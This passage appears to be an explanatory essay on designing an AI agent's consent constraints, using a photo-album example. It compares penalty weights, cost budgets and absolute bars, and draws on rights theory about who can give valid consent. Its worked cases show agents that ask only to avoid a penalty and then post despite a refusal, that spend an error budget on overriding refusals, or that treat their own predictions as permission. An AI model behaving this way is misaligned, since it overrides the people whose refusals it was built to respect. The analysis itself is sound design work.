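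The repair cost must be added to c_Ben, not replace it. Suppose a designer dropped c_Ben and penalized the agent only for breaches it failed to repair, and an apology cost 1, the same as a question. The agent could post the whole album without asking and then apologize to Ben, for a net value of 10 − 1 = 9. Asking first is worth only 7.4, so the agent would post the photo every time, including the 40 per cent of cases in which Ben would have refused.

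Forgiveness should probably stay out of the costs. Only Ben can forgive the agent or Ana, and the state could record that he has. But if c_repair went on accumulating until he forgave them, the agent would have a reason to keep writing to him. It is safer to let the duty end once the agent has explained, apologized if necessary and put right what it can, whether or not Ben accepts the apology.

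## Choosing between a penalty, a budget and an absolute bar

The cost c_Ben has no effect on the agent until the designer decides how to use it. The calculations so far use a budget of zero, which amounts to an absolute bar. The designer could instead allow a positive budget, or set a penalty weight λ, which deducts λ units of reward for each unit of cost. The album example is simple enough to compare the three options exactly.

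As before, the whole album is worth 10 to Ana, the album without Ben's photo is worth 6, asking Ben subtracts 1, and he says yes with probability 0.6. The agent has four policies worth considering.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected cost | Value with penalty weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the photo out without asking | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Ask, and honour a refusal | 7.4 | 0 | 7.4 |
| Ask, and post whatever Ben says | 9 | 0.4 | 9 − 0.4λ |
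| Post without asking | 10 | 1 | 10 − λ |

Posting without asking always has a cost of 1, but an agent that asks Ben and then posts whatever he says breaches his claim only when he refuses, which is 40 per cent of the time.

### How large a penalty has to be

When the penalty is small, the agent doesn't bother to ask. Posting without asking beats asking and posting regardless when

10 − λ > 9 − 0.4λ, which means 0.6λ < 1, or λ < 5/3.

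Asking costs Ana 1 and saves the penalty whenever Ben says yes, so it pays only if 0.6λ is more than 1.

Above 5/3 the agent asks, but it still doesn't honour a refusal until the penalty is much larger. Posting regardless beats honouring a refusal when

9 − 0.4λ > 7.4, which means 0.4λ < 1.6, or λ < 4.

The 4 is the difference between the album with Ben's photo and the album without it. Once Ben has refused, posting gains Ana 4 and costs λ, so only a weight above 4 makes the agent leave the photo out. (At exactly 5/3 or 4, the agent is indifferent between the two policies on either side.)

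When the penalty's weight is between the two thresholds, the agent asks Ben only because a yes would cancel the penalty, and it posts even if he says no. With a weight of 2, for example, asking and posting regardless is worth 8.2, posting without asking is worth 8, and honouring a refusal is worth 7.4. As long as Ben keeps agreeing, neither he nor Ana can tell this agent from one that would have respected a refusal.

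The upper threshold depends only on how much Ana wants the photo, not on how likely Ben is to refuse or how much he would mind. A weight of 5 is enough for this album, but if Ana later needs a picture for her business and using Ben's adds 12 in value, the agent will override him. A designer who relies on a penalty therefore has to know in advance the most that any breach could be worth to the principal.

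### Why a budget goes to refusals

A budget seems to avoid this problem, because reward and cost no longer share a scale. Suppose the designer allows an expected cost of 0.2, perhaps thinking of it as a tolerable error rate. Starting from the policy of asking and honouring refusals, which is worth 7.4 and costs nothing, the agent can spend the budget in two ways. It can sometimes post without asking, which yields 10 instead of 7.4, a gain of 2.6 per unit of cost. Or it can sometimes post after a refusal, which yields a gain of 4 per unit of cost. The second is the better buy, so the whole budget goes there. Ben refuses with probability 0.4, so 0.2 is enough to override half of his refusals, and the album is then worth

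7.4 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.2.

Using the same budget to post without asking would give only 7.92, so the best policy is to ask Ben every time and toss a coin if he says no.

The same thing happens with any positive budget, provided that asking is worthwhile. After a yes, the agent needs no budget. If it included the photo before asking, it would use up budget on something Ben might well have permitted. After a refusal, breaching Ben's claim is the only way to get his photo into the album, so this is when the agent gains the most from each unit of budget. The designer meant the budget to allow for occasional mistakes, but the agent uses it to breach Ben's claim deliberately, when he has made his wishes clearest.

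A small budget can also be more permissive than it looks. If Ben refuses with probability q, a budget of d lets the agent override a share d/q of his refusals, up to all of them. Someone who turns down one request in twenty gets no protection from a budget of 0.05. The budget therefore gives the least protection to people who rarely refuse, though they may have a strong reason when they do.

One fix is to split the cost in two, with a budget of zero for posting after a refusal and 0.2 for posting without asking. The agent then posts without asking one time in five and honours every refusal it hears. This policy is worth 7.92 to Ana, and in 8 per cent of cases the agent publishes a photo that Ben would have refused. The split is better for Ben than the coin toss, but it gives the agent a reason not to find out what he thinks.

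With a zero budget, the agent's only option is to ask and honour the answer, which yields 7.4. Such a budget rules out any chance of a breach, however small, which causes trouble if the designer counts accidents as breaches. Suppose the upload tool attaches the wrong file once in ten thousand uploads. The agent could then never post any album from a folder that contained Ben's photo. Any doubt about whether Ben consented has the same effect if it counts as a cost. It makes more sense to apply the zero budget to what the agent chooses to publish, and to give accidents a separate cost with a small positive budget.

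### When two people can refuse

Ana wants Carla's photo more than she wants Ben's. Suppose Carla's photo adds 8 to the album's value where Ben's adds 4, so the whole album is worth 18. One message asks them both, for the same delay of 1, and each independently says yes with probability 0.6. An agent that honours every refusal earns

18 − 1 − 0.4 × 4 − 0.4 × 8 = 12.2.

Suppose the designer adds their costs together and sets one budget of 0.2. Overriding Ben gains 4 per unit of cost and overriding Carla gains 8, so the agent uses the whole budget to override half of Carla's refusals and none of Ben's, for a total of 13.8. It starts overriding Ben only when the budget exceeds 0.4, which is enough to override all of Carla's refusals. A single penalty weight has a similar effect. With a weight of 5, the agent always honours Ben's refusals and never honours Carla's.

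Separate budgets of 0.1 for Ben and Carla limit the risk to each, so Carla no longer bears all of it just because Ana likes her picture. The agent overrides a quarter of Ben's refusals and a quarter of Carla's, and Ana gets 13.4.

Within each budget, though, the agent still uses the allowance to override refusals. If Ben's budget covers a whole year of albums, the agent will save it for the picture Ana wants most. The expected number of breaches also grows with the number of people, so budgets of 0.1 for each of fifty friends allow five in total. Separate budgets spread the breaches more fairly, but only a budget of zero for each person prevents them.

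### Why no single reward matches a constraint

A penalty subtracts the cost from the reward, leaving the single number that most training methods expect. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines when one reward can replace several separate objectives. It considers rewards that are *scalar*, meaning a single number, and *Markovian*, meaning that they depend only on the present state and action. The replacement succeeds only if the single reward ranks all policies, good and bad, in the same order as the original objectives do together.

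Skalse and Abate prove in Theorem 1 that if any such reward gives the right order, a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. For the album, this means that if no weighting of Ana's reward and Ben's cost gives the right order, no reward does, so looking for a cleverer one won't help. They compare their theorem to one that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, under which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if it meets certain conditions.

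Their Corollary 5 applies this to constrained objectives. Policies that miss the constraint rank below those that meet it, and they rank higher the closer they come to meeting it. Policies that meet it rank by their main reward. A single reward can reproduce this order only if the two objectives already agree about every policy, every policy meets the constraint, or no policy does better than the constraint's threshold. None of these applies to Ben's budget of 0.2, since some policies cost 0 and others cost 1.

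The album shows why. Three policies are enough:

- ask and honour every refusal, with reward 7.4 and cost 0;
- ask and override half of all refusals, with reward 8.2 and cost 0.2;
- ask and override every refusal, with reward 9 and cost 0.4.

Of the three policies, overriding half the refusals is best under the budget, because honouring every refusal earns less reward and overriding every refusal exceeds the budget. But its reward and cost are both halfway between those of the other two policies, so any weighted sum also puts its score halfway between theirs, and it can never score higher than both. With a weight of 4, all three policies score 7.4, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

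A zero budget needs a separate argument, because it falls under one of the corollary's exceptions: no policy can have a cost below zero. Theorem 1 still rules out a single reward. Under a zero budget, leaving Ben's photo out without asking ranks above any policy that ever overrides him. Suppose the agent asks and then overrides a share ε of his refusals, for a reward of 7.4 + 1.6ε and a cost of 0.4ε. To rank this policy below leaving the photo out, a penalty needs

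7.4 + 1.6ε − 0.4ελ < 6, or λ > 4 + 3.5/ε.

If the agent overrides every refusal, a penalty weight above 7.5 is enough. If it overrides one in a hundred, the weight must exceed 354. The required weight grows without limit as the share of overridden refusals approaches zero, so no finite penalty reproduces the ranking that an absolute bar imposes.

Penalties can still produce the right behaviour. Skalse and Abate also show that if the designer wants one particular policy, and it is stationary and deterministic (it always takes the same action in the same state), some reward makes it the best one. The reward can be 0 for the right action in each state and −1 for every other action. "Ask, post the photo after a yes, leave it out after a no" is a policy of this kind if the state records Ben's answer. Even the ordinary penalty works here, since the best policy honours his refusal at any weight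 above 4.

The ranking of policies below the best one matters because training often stops short of the best, which is why Skalse and Abate define a task by its ranking of policies. With a penalty weight of 5, asking and honouring refusals scores 7.4, asking and overriding every refusal scores 7, and leaving the photo out scores 6. If training stops at the second-best policy, Ana has an agent that overrides Ben's refusals. An absolute bar would have ranked the harmless policy, leaving the photo out, second. So a large penalty can be good enough for a small problem that a planner can solve exactly, but it offers much less assurance for an agent that learns by trial and error in a complicated environment. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms that instead train on a constraint directly or put one objective strictly before another.

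### Side constraints and thresholds

The calculations don't settle whether anything should ever outweigh Ben's refusal. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), distinguished two ways rights might enter into a decision. They might be part of the goal, so that an agent tries to minimize violations along with pursuing whatever else it wants. Or they might be side constraints, which limit how an agent may pursue any goal. He preferred side constraints. He argued that using a person for other people's ends ignores that "his is the only life he has" (quoted in Fraser Institute, 2022). Ana's enjoyment of the album does not make up for Ben's loss of privacy, because Ben is not the one who enjoys it.

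A penalty makes Ben's right part of the goal, and a zero budget is the closest a CMDP comes to a side constraint. A positive budget is harder to defend on either view, because it permits some breaches and forbids others regardless of how much good each would do.

Nozick's argument may not justify an absolute bar. Arneson's *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) objects that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons might show that rights resist trade-offs without showing that they rule out every trade-off. Nozick largely set aside whether side constraints hold even when breaching one would avert a catastrophe.

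Moderate deontologists think that a constraint can give way when enough is at stake. In Brink's *Two Conceptions of Rights* (2023), a moderate constraint forbids a surgeon to kill one patient to save two, but does not always forbid killing one innocent person to save a very large number. Christa Johnson describes this as a threshold, above which agents may infringe the constraint. The benefit of making a holiday album never comes near such a threshold, but the benefit of identifying a hit-and-run driver from the number plate in the background of Ben's photo might.

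Like a moderate constraint, a penalty yields to large enough stakes, but it models such a constraint poorly. Once a life and a nicer album are both converted to reward, they differ only in amount. If the weight is 5, the agent overrides Ben's claim for anything worth more than 5 to Ana, including her vanity. The surgeon case also shows that the benefit must be far larger than the harm, but if a designer sets λ equal to the harm Ben suffers, the agent overrides him as soon as the benefit is slightly larger.

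A better model keeps the bar and writes the exception separately. The designer adds an emergency flag to the state and a second cost, c_bar, which equals c_Ben when the flag is off and 0 when it is on. The zero budget applies to c_bar. c_Ben itself doesn't change, so the agent still owes Ben an explanation afterwards. As with consent, the update rule has to specify who can switch the flag on, because the bar gives no protection if Ana can declare an emergency whenever she wants a picture.

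An absolute bar can also leave the agent with no acceptable policy when two people's claims conflict. Brink separates *contributory* rights, which count heavily in a decision but can be outweighed, from *resultant* rights, which state the decision's outcome and so can't be. He thinks people use both ideas, but that conflicts between rights make sense only for contributory ones. Suppose the agent has promised Carla that a group photo will stay online until her grandmother has seen it tomorrow, and Ben, who is also in it, withdraws his consent tonight. Leaving the photo up breaches Ben's claim, and taking it down breaches Carla's. Giving each claim a zero budget treats both as resultant rights, but no policy can satisfy both, so the CMDP has no solution.

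The designer therefore has to decide beforehand which claim prevails, or give the agent a rule for cases where every option breaches a duty. For the group photo, Ben's claim seems stronger, because the promise to Carla was about a picture that the agent could show only with his permission. The agent would then take the photo down and owe Carla an explanation.

### Posting first and paying afterwards

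Perhaps the agent could post Ben's photo without permission as long as Ana compensates him. Nozick pictured each person's rights as a boundary, and in his fourth chapter he asked why society should ever forbid people to cross a boundary if they compensate the person it protects. He defined full compensation as enough to leave the victim no worse off than before.

Suppose appearing in the album would be as bad for Ben as losing 2 units, and the designer sets the penalty weight at 2 to match. This weight lies between 5/3 and 4, so the agent asks Ben and then posts even if he refuses. The penalty only lowers the agent's score, so Ana must pay Ben to compensate him. Each time the agent overrides him, Ana gains 4, pays 2 and keeps 2, while Ben ends up no better or worse off. If the agent had needed his consent, he could have held out for any price between 2 and 4 and received some of the gain.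 Nozick objected to allowing boundary crossings in return for full compensation partly because the person who crosses gets the entire benefit of the exchange.

Nozick also argued that people would dread an assault even if they knew the attacker would have to compensate them, and that those who spent years in fear but were never attacked would get nothing. This argument is weaker for publishing photographs than for breaking arms, but it still has some force if Ben's friends stop letting Ana take pictures because her agent might publish them.

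Yet Nozick did not want to prohibit every boundary crossing that the victim hadn't agreed to beforehand. Sometimes nobody can know in advance whose boundary an act will cross, or finding and asking everyone would cost far more than compensating them later. If Ana photographs a festival crowd, these difficulties might justify posting the picture and taking it down if somebody objects. They don't apply to her agent in Ben's case, since it can reach him with one message at a cost of 1.

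Nozick thought compensation could also be owed to the people a prohibition restricts. *The Essential Robert Nozick* (Fraser Institute, 2023) explains his view that a dominant protective agency may stop people from enforcing their own rights, because private enforcement puts others at risk, but must compensate them for the restriction. This is relevant to rules that forbid merely risky posts. A ban on all crowd pictures takes something from Ana even when nobody in the picture would have minded, whereas a bar on posting Ben's photo after he has refused takes nothing she was entitled to.

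### Breaching one right now to avoid breaching more later

Many philosophers are puzzled by a feature of side constraints known as the paradox of deontology. *Deontology, Rationality, and Agent-Centered Restrictions* (Hogan 2010) quotes Samuel Scheffler's definition of a restriction that an agent may not violate, at least sometimes, even when violating it would minimize the total number of its violations. If violations are so bad, it is hard to see why fewer would not be better.

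A common answer is that each agent is responsible mainly for its own acts. The earlier rule that Ben's cost should depend on who posts the photo applies this answer. But the answer gives no guidance when the agent would commit all the breaches itself. This version of the problem takes its name from Johnson's *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (2019).

Suppose the agent has scheduled an upload for next Sunday that includes a photo of Carla and one of her brother, and both have since withdrawn their consent. The website doesn't let the agent cancel the upload, only replace it with a smaller one that goes out today. The only smaller one available contains the photo of Ben, who has refused consent. The agent must therefore either wrong one person today by making the switch or wrong two people in a week by doing nothing.

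Cote (2021), in *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations*, argues that people in this position have a duty to choose the smaller number, as long as the later violations would be of rights at least as stringent. Cote relies on widely accepted requirements of consistency between a person's choices at different times. Steuwer, in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, disagrees, arguing that an agent may not minimize even its own violations because what matters is its relation to each person it might wrong. On this view, the agent can't justify itself to Ben by pointing out that it would otherwise have wronged Carla and her brother.

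An argument that starts from the victim also supports Steuwer's conclusion. According to *The Paradox of Deontology* (Bruns 2021), which builds on work by Frances Kamm, constraints express the inviolable moral status of persons. A rule against sacrificing one person to save two others from the same treatment raises the standing of all three, including the two it leaves without help. Ben's standing would then be the same whether the agent or somebody else committed the later breaches.

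A designer who adds up costs over time takes Cote's side, probably without thinking about it. Posting Ben's photo today has a total cost of 1, and waiting has a total cost of 2. If Ana doesn't care which upload goes out, any positive penalty weight makes the agent post Ben's photo, and so does a shared budget of 1. A shared budget of zero rules out both options, but if the agent then falls back on the option closest to the limit, it still posts Ben's photo.

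The discount factor can reverse this. If each day's costs count for 0.9 times as much as the previous day's, two breaches a week from now count as 2 × 0.9⁷, or about 0.96, less than the 1 for a breach today. The agent therefore leaves Ben's photo alone and wrongs Carla and her brother. Designers usually choose the discount factor for technical reasons, and nothing in Cote's argument or Steuwer's suggests that a week's delay makes wronging somebody less serious.

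A designer who agrees with Steuwer needs a different constraint that checks each action separately and forbids any with a cost above zero, even if it would prevent later breaches. When a policy with no breaches exists, this rule and a zero budget on total cost allow the same behaviour. They differ once something has gone wrong, as with the scheduled upload. The step-by-step rule then keeps the agent from posting Ben's photo today but doesn't prevent Sunday's upload, so the agent should at least warn Carla and her brother.

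Adding up costs across several agents raises the same issue. In one of Bruns's cases, Bruce can push one man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that is about to kill five people. He doesn't want to, but if he refuses, his sidekick Robin will push two men off another bridge to stop it. Bruns holds that Bruce still may not push. If Ana runs two agents and the designer gives them a single cost total, the first agent has a reason to make the same kind of forbidden trade, posting one photo without consent so that the second won't post two. The designer can remove that reason by giving each agent its own total.

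The choice is easier when all the breaches would wrong the same person. If the scheduled upload contained two photos of Ben and the replacement only one, the agent could ask him which he prefers. If he picked the smaller upload, it would no longer breach his claim, and its cost would fall to zero.

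## Deciding who can give consent and whether it is valid

The agent's behaviour depends on when c_Ben falls to zero, however the designer enforces that cost. This has been simple so far because Ben is an adult who can read and answer a message. Suppose another picture in Ana's album shows Ben's two-year-old daughter, Lucy, on a beach. If the agent has to wait for Lucy's own consent, it must leave the picture out for years, but if it needs no consent from people who can't answer, Lucy has no protection.

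### Two theories of what a right does

Philosophers have two main theories of what rights do for the people who hold them, and these lead to different conclusions about Lucy. On the *will theory*, a right gives its holder control over somebody else's duty. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the holder "a small scale sovereign". Ben has a right over his photo, on this theory, because he can keep the agent's duty in place or lift it. On the *interest theory*, a right serves its holder's interests. In Joseph Raz's version, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has a right if they are capable of having rights and, other things being equal, an aspect of their well-being is reason enough to hold others to a duty. Ben then has a right because exposure could harm him, whether or not he can waive that right.

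Neither Lucy nor a patient in a coma controls anyone's duties, so will theorists have to conclude that neither has rights. Few people accept this. Infants surely have a right not to be tortured, as Neil MacCormick argued. Will theorists can answer that Lucy's parents exercise her control for her, but they must then explain why the control is hers rather than her parents'. The encyclopedia reports that they struggle to do so without circular reasoning. The will theory also rules out rights that the holder cannot waive, such as the right not to be enslaved.

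Interest theorists can accept that infants and patients have rights and that some rights can't be waived, but their theory fits other cases badly. You may have a strong interest in a lottery paying out on your spouse's winning ticket, but the claim to the money is your spouse's. A judge has the right to sentence a convict to life in prison, but no interest of the judge's could justify that right.

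Sreenivasan combines the theories by holding that a claim-right gives its holder as much control over another person's duty as advances the holder's interests. Ben probably has complete control over duties concerning his holiday photos. Lucy has no control yet, although she still has the right. A power to sell oneself into slavery would presumably advance nobody's interests, so nobody has it.

A designer can use this idea without settling the debate. The list of duties has a column naming each duty's holder, and it needs a second naming whoever can lift the duty. Ben's name goes in both columns for his own photo. Lucy's name goes in the first column for hers, and the designer has to decide what goes in the second.

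### Claims that consent cannot lift

There are some claims that nobody can waive. In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, Feinberg (1977) distinguished *discretionary* rights, which let the holder choose whether to do something, from *mandatory* rights, which the holder can exercise in only one way. The right to travel is discretionary because it includes the right to stay at home. Children's right to education is mandatory because they also have a duty to go to school. Feinberg found mandatory rights reasonable for children but demeaning for adults, because they treat something as good for a person regardless of what that person thinks.

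Feinberg argued that an inalienable right need not be mandatory. People often assume it must be because they confuse giving up a right with giving up the thing it protects. Someone who gives away all their money keeps the right to acquire more, but someone who sells themselves into slavery gives up the right to liberty itself. Feinberg used this distinction to reconcile a right to die with Thomas Jefferson's inalienable right to life. A patient who asks a doctor to end their life gives up the life but keeps the right to it, and can change their mind until the doctor acts.

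Feinberg imagined a spring festival in which armed volunteers hunt one another in a forest for an hour. Nobody who enters can regain the right not to be killed until the hour is up. He placed this case between the patient's request and the slave's contract.

Each of these arrangements corresponds to a different update rule for the consent state. If Ben's waiver is like the patient's, he can change his entry from "yes" to "withdrawn" whenever he likes. If it is like the festival, his withdrawal has no effect until a fixed date, and if it is like the slave's contract, his withdrawal never has any effect. A designer can therefore make Ben's claim inalienable by requiring that, from every value of x_Ben, some act of Ben's leads to a value at which posting has a cost of 1. Under this requirement, if Ben says that nobody need ever ask him about photos again, the agent can stop asking, but if he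 objects next year, it has to honour the objection. A fixed term might be fair if Ana is about to pay a printer for fifty copies, provided Ben knows that he is agreeing to a fixed term.

A mandatory claim is simpler to write, because the cost is 1 whatever the record contains. An intimate picture of a child clearly calls for one. Adults should have few mandatory claims. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* describes Feinberg's view that adults may waive or transfer almost all the rights that protect their autonomy. When an adult's consent seems insufficient, it is often because someone else also has a claim. If Ben is happy for Ana to publish the address he shares with a flatmate, the designer should keep Ben's claim waivable and add a separate entry that the flatmate can change.

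| Picture | Whose claim | Who can lift the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Ben on holiday, for six friends | Ben | Ben |
| Lucy on the beach, for six friends | Lucy | Her guardian, until she can decide for herself |
| Carla's father, unconscious after an operation | Carla's father | Carla's father, once he wakes |
| An intimate picture of Lucy | Lucy | Nobody |

A guardian's power to consent for a child should be narrower than an adult's power to consent for themselves, because it exists to protect the child. Ben may agree to a picture that makes him look ridiculous. But if he agrees to a picture that will embarrass Lucy at school in order to attract visitors to his own page, he is using her claim for his benefit. The agent can't reliably judge each picture, but the designer can decide in advance that a guardian's consent covers sharing with small, known audiences and not on public pages. Lucy should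 also have more say as she gets older. At ten, her refusal should probably keep a picture offline even if Ben agrees, and later the power should pass to her entirely.

Carla's father will soon be able to answer for himself, and a holiday album can wait until then. If he were never going to recover, someone else would have to decide. Vallentyne proposes that whether an act infringes a right depends on the holder's actual valid consent or dissent, on their hypothetical consent or dissent, and on how the act affects their interests. On an account like this, a representative might agree to share the kind of family picture that Carla's father had always liked to share, but not one of him in a hospital bed.

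### When a photo shows several people

Suppose Ana also wants to post a group photo of five friends. Four agree and Ben refuses. The designer could require unanimity, follow the majority, or give each person a veto, so that the photo goes up unless someone objects. Unanimity and a veto both keep this photo offline, but a missing reply blocks a photo under unanimity and not under a veto. Suppose instead that each friend independently says yes with probability 0.6, says no with probability 0.1, and otherwise doesn't reply.

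| Rule | Chance the photo goes up | Chance it goes up despite a refusal | Chance it goes up without everyone's yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Majority (at least three say yes) | 68% | 22% | 60% |
| Veto | 59% | 0% | 51% |

Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, puts unanimity and majority into one formula. Let sᵢ be person i's stake in a decision, and let yᵢ be 1 if that person consents and 0 if not. The group authorizes the decision when

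Σᵢ sᵢyᵢ ≥ θ Σᵢ sᵢ,

where θ is a threshold above 0 and no higher than 1. If all five friends have equal stakes, the four who agree hold 0.8 of the total, which is enough for any threshold up to 0.8. If Ben is in the foreground in his swimming trunks and has a stake of 6 to everyone else's 1, they hold only 0.4, and a majority rule keeps the photo offline. With θ = 1, the sizes of the stakes make no difference, provided that everyone with a claim has a stake above zero. Farzulla's "axiom" is this unanimous case, and he insists that lower thresholds relax the principle and do not satisfy it.

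For most group photos, Hohfeld's scheme supports requiring everyone's consent, without any new axiom. Each friend has a separate claim over the use of their own face, so four friends who waive their own claims can't waive Ben's. A majority rule suits a claim that a group holds as one body, such as a band's claim over its name, if the members have accepted that rule for their shared affairs. Only giving each friend a veto protects them too little, because friends who never saw the message would lose their claims by default.

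Requiring unanimity is not unfair to the four who want the photo online, because they have no claim on Ben to let them show his face, and the agent can often crop or blur him so that nobody recognizes him. The agent needs consent only from people who have a claim. Singh, who also uses the example of a joint picture, suggests that ideally everyone whom an action might adversely affect should consent to it, and Farzulla likewise starts from affected interests. That is too broad here, because it would include Carla's former boyfriend, who may hate to see her enjoying herself but, like the lottery winner's spouse, has an interest and no claim.

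### Whether consent is a state of mind or a message

The consent state records what people communicate, but philosophers disagree about whether people must communicate consent to lift a duty. *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* (Healey, 2022) describes both sides. Heidi Hurd and Kimberly Ferzan think consent is mental. They argue that if consent matters because it lets people control their own lives, then choosing must be enough, without expressing the choice.

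Renée Bolinger defends the view that people give consent by communicating it. She imagines a world in which a surgeon wrongs a patient unless the patient has a stable, autonomous desire for the operation. The surgeon cannot see this desire, and if the patient turned out not to have it, she would have wronged him and would owe him compensation. She may therefore refuse to operate, however firmly he asks. If saying yes in a recognized way is enough to give permission, the patient takes on that risk and can have his operation.

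The theories disagree when what Ben thinks doesn't match what he says.

| Case | Mental view | Communicative view | Hybrid view: both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben is willing and says yes | Duty lifted | Duty lifted | Duty lifted |
| Ben is willing but tells nobody | Duty lifted | Duty stands | Duty stands |
| Ben says yes out of politeness but is unwilling | Duty stands | Duty lifted | Duty stands |

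Singh notes that the mental view doesn't explain how a private thought changes what other people may do, and that the communicative view has trouble with mistakes, as when Ben taps "yes" while reaching for "no". Larry Alexander, whom Singh cites, separates wrongdoing from culpability. On his mental view, an agent that relies on Ben's polite yes wrongs him but isn't culpable, because it believes that he consents. An agent that posts while Ben is silently willing doesn't wrong him, but it is culpable because it acted without believing that he consented.

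Each view would have the agent record something different. On the mental view, the record should estimate how willing Ben is, and his message is one piece of evidence among others. On the communicative view, the message is the operative fact, so the agent should store it with its exact wording and time. The hybrid view needs the message and any sign that Ben didn't mean it. (Apeiron and colleagues' model, with its mental act and behavioural act, is a hybrid of this kind.)

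The mental view is risky to build into an agent, because software that predicts people's preferences could then treat its own predictions as permission. If Ben has agreed to have his last thirty photos posted, the agent might estimate a 98 per cent chance that he is willing to have the next one posted, and post it without asking. Requiring a communicated yes prevents this. Evidence that Ben didn't mean his yes can still give the agent a reason to check with him.

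Healey proposes a *publicity condition*, under which an act counts as consent only if both people can observe it and both know that they both can. He compares consent to a traffic light that one person controls and both can see. Suppose Ben writes to his sister that he loves the photo, and Ana's agent can read their chat. Ben doesn't know the agent can read it, so he hasn't consented.

*Consent, uptake, and wronging (2025)* defends the further requirement that the person receiving consent must recognize it. Suppose Ben's yes arrives at three o'clock, the agent posts the photo at five past without checking for messages, and it finds his reply an hour later. On this view, the agent has still breached its duty to Ben, because his consent played no part in its decision. A cost function that depends on the agent's own record gives the same result, because x_Ben was still set to "not asked" when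 the agent posted. If the designer later recalculates the cost from the times of the messages, the cost is 0. Choosing between these two methods therefore means taking a position on whether consent must be recognized to be valid.

### Singh's criteria for valid consent

Consent can be invalid even when it is sincere and public. Singh lists nine criteria for valid consent and groups them using Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication. Visibility and free will concern the act of consenting; truth, capacity, cognition and attention concern the consenter's mind; and statutes, power and honesty concern the social setting. Ana's agent can observe some of these better than others.

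| Criterion | Can the agent observe it? | What could stand in for it |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility: Ben communicates his consent | Yes, if the message reaches it | The stored message, with its sender and time |
| Free will: nobody coerces him | Only if a threat appears in messages it can read | A private way to refuse without giving reasons |
| Truth: his beliefs are true and complete | It knows what it told him, but not what he believes | A request that shows the picture, the viewers and the end date |
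| Capacity: he is mentally fit | Rarely | A presumption for adults, which an incoherent reply suspends |
| Cognition: he has the relevant beliefs and intentions | No | A reply that identifies the picture, not just "ok" |
| Attention: he thinks about what he is doing | Only through signs such as how fast he replied | A short request with no answer ticked in advance |
| Statutes: he meets legal conditions such as a minimum age | Partly | A date of birth, or a guardian's confirmation |
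| Power: the person asking does not dominate him | Partly, if it knows that Ana is his manager | A note of their relationship, and answers that Ana can't see |
| Honesty: the person asking does not mislead him | For its own messages, but not for what Ana told him | A comparison of the request with the planned action |

If the agent needed separate proof of all nine conditions and was 97 per cent sure of each, independently, it would be only 76 per cent sure that the consent was valid, and it would post hardly any albums. It makes more sense to require positive evidence where the agent can get it easily, as with visibility, its own honesty and the facts it gives Ben. For capacity and coercion, it can presume there is no problem unless something suggests otherwise. That presumption is reasonable when sharing a photo with six friends, but not when someone is consenting to a medical operation.

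The truth criterion is too strict if taken literally, because nobody's beliefs are complete. Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, hold that a person must understand what they are authorizing. Ben has to know which picture Ana wants to post and who will see it, but not how the website compresses the file.

Coercion is difficult even in theory. *Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (Enoch, 2023) begins with a man who agrees to hand over money because the person demanding it will otherwise beat him up. His consent is plainly invalid. It is less clear whether consent is valid when the threat comes from someone other than the person who receives it. If Ben's brother has threatened him into agreeing, Ana's agent has threatened nobody and may have no way to find out about the threat. (Pressure from the agent itself is a separate problem, because a designer can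 prevent it.) Whether or not Ben's consent is valid, the agent should take the photo down once it learns of the threat, because keeping it up would only make Ana's album slightly nicer.

The record therefore has to allow for defects in consent that are discovered later. Suppose Ben says yes, the agent posts the photo, and the agent then learns that Ana had told Ben the page was private when it wasn't. The agent recorded a cost of 0, but it posted the photo without valid consent. The agent should change x_Ben back to "not asked", take the photo down, and set z_Ben to "explanation owed", or to "apology owed" if it could have checked the page itself. Ana owes Ben an apology in either case.

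### What a valid yes covers

Even when Ben's consent is valid, the cost stays at 1 for any action, picture, audience, purpose or time he didn't agree to. The audience can change without anybody posting anything. If Ben agreed to six viewers and the agent then accepts a seventh person's request to follow Ana's page, his photo reaches someone he didn't agree to. Accepting the request should therefore count as an action that can breach Ben's claim, and before accepting it the agent should hide the photo from that person or ask Ben again.

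Purposes are harder to track because the same upload can serve several. If Ben agreed to the picture being used in a birthday album and Ana wants to use it to advertise her business, the agent may send the same file to the same page for either purpose. The cost function can distinguish the two uses only if the state or the action includes the purpose, and the agent usually has to rely on what Ana says the purpose is.

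Each person in a group photo may consent to a different scope of use, and the agent may act only where those scopes overlap. If Ben allows all six friends to see the photo until the end of June, and Carla allows only four of them but sets no end date, those four can see it until the end of June. The agent's action need not match the consent exactly when the difference is trivial. Ben's consent surely covers correcting the red-eye in his photo, for example. A sensible test is whether the change affects anything he would have had reason to consider before agreeing, such as who sees him or what he appears to be doing.

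### When people have no real choice

Many people distrust consent because of the way companies ask for it. Singh traces this practice to a doctrine called *notice and choice*, which he attributes to Alan Westin. An organization tells people what information it will collect, store, use or share, and asks them to agree. The doctrine spread because it is easy to implement, and it now appears in software licences and requests to track website visitors. Critics object that people cannot work out how companies will combine their information. The terms are complex and non-negotiable, so people accept whatever a company offers. By Singh's criteria, a click on "I agree" is visible but often fails to meet the criteria of truth, attention and power.

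A similar objection comes from political philosophy. John Locke held that a government needs the consent of each person it rules, but he counted merely living in its territory as consent. Hanna Pitkin pointed out that such a government treats people who consent exactly like people who don't, so their consent makes no difference. She concluded that a government's legitimacy depends on its moral character. Designers can apply her argument by asking what would have happened if the person had refused. If Ben's refusal would have led to the same post, his consent should not lower any cost.

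An organization cannot prove that people consent by showing that few of them complain. Farzulla warns against treating low resistance as authorization, since people may be unable to leave or may lose something by objecting.

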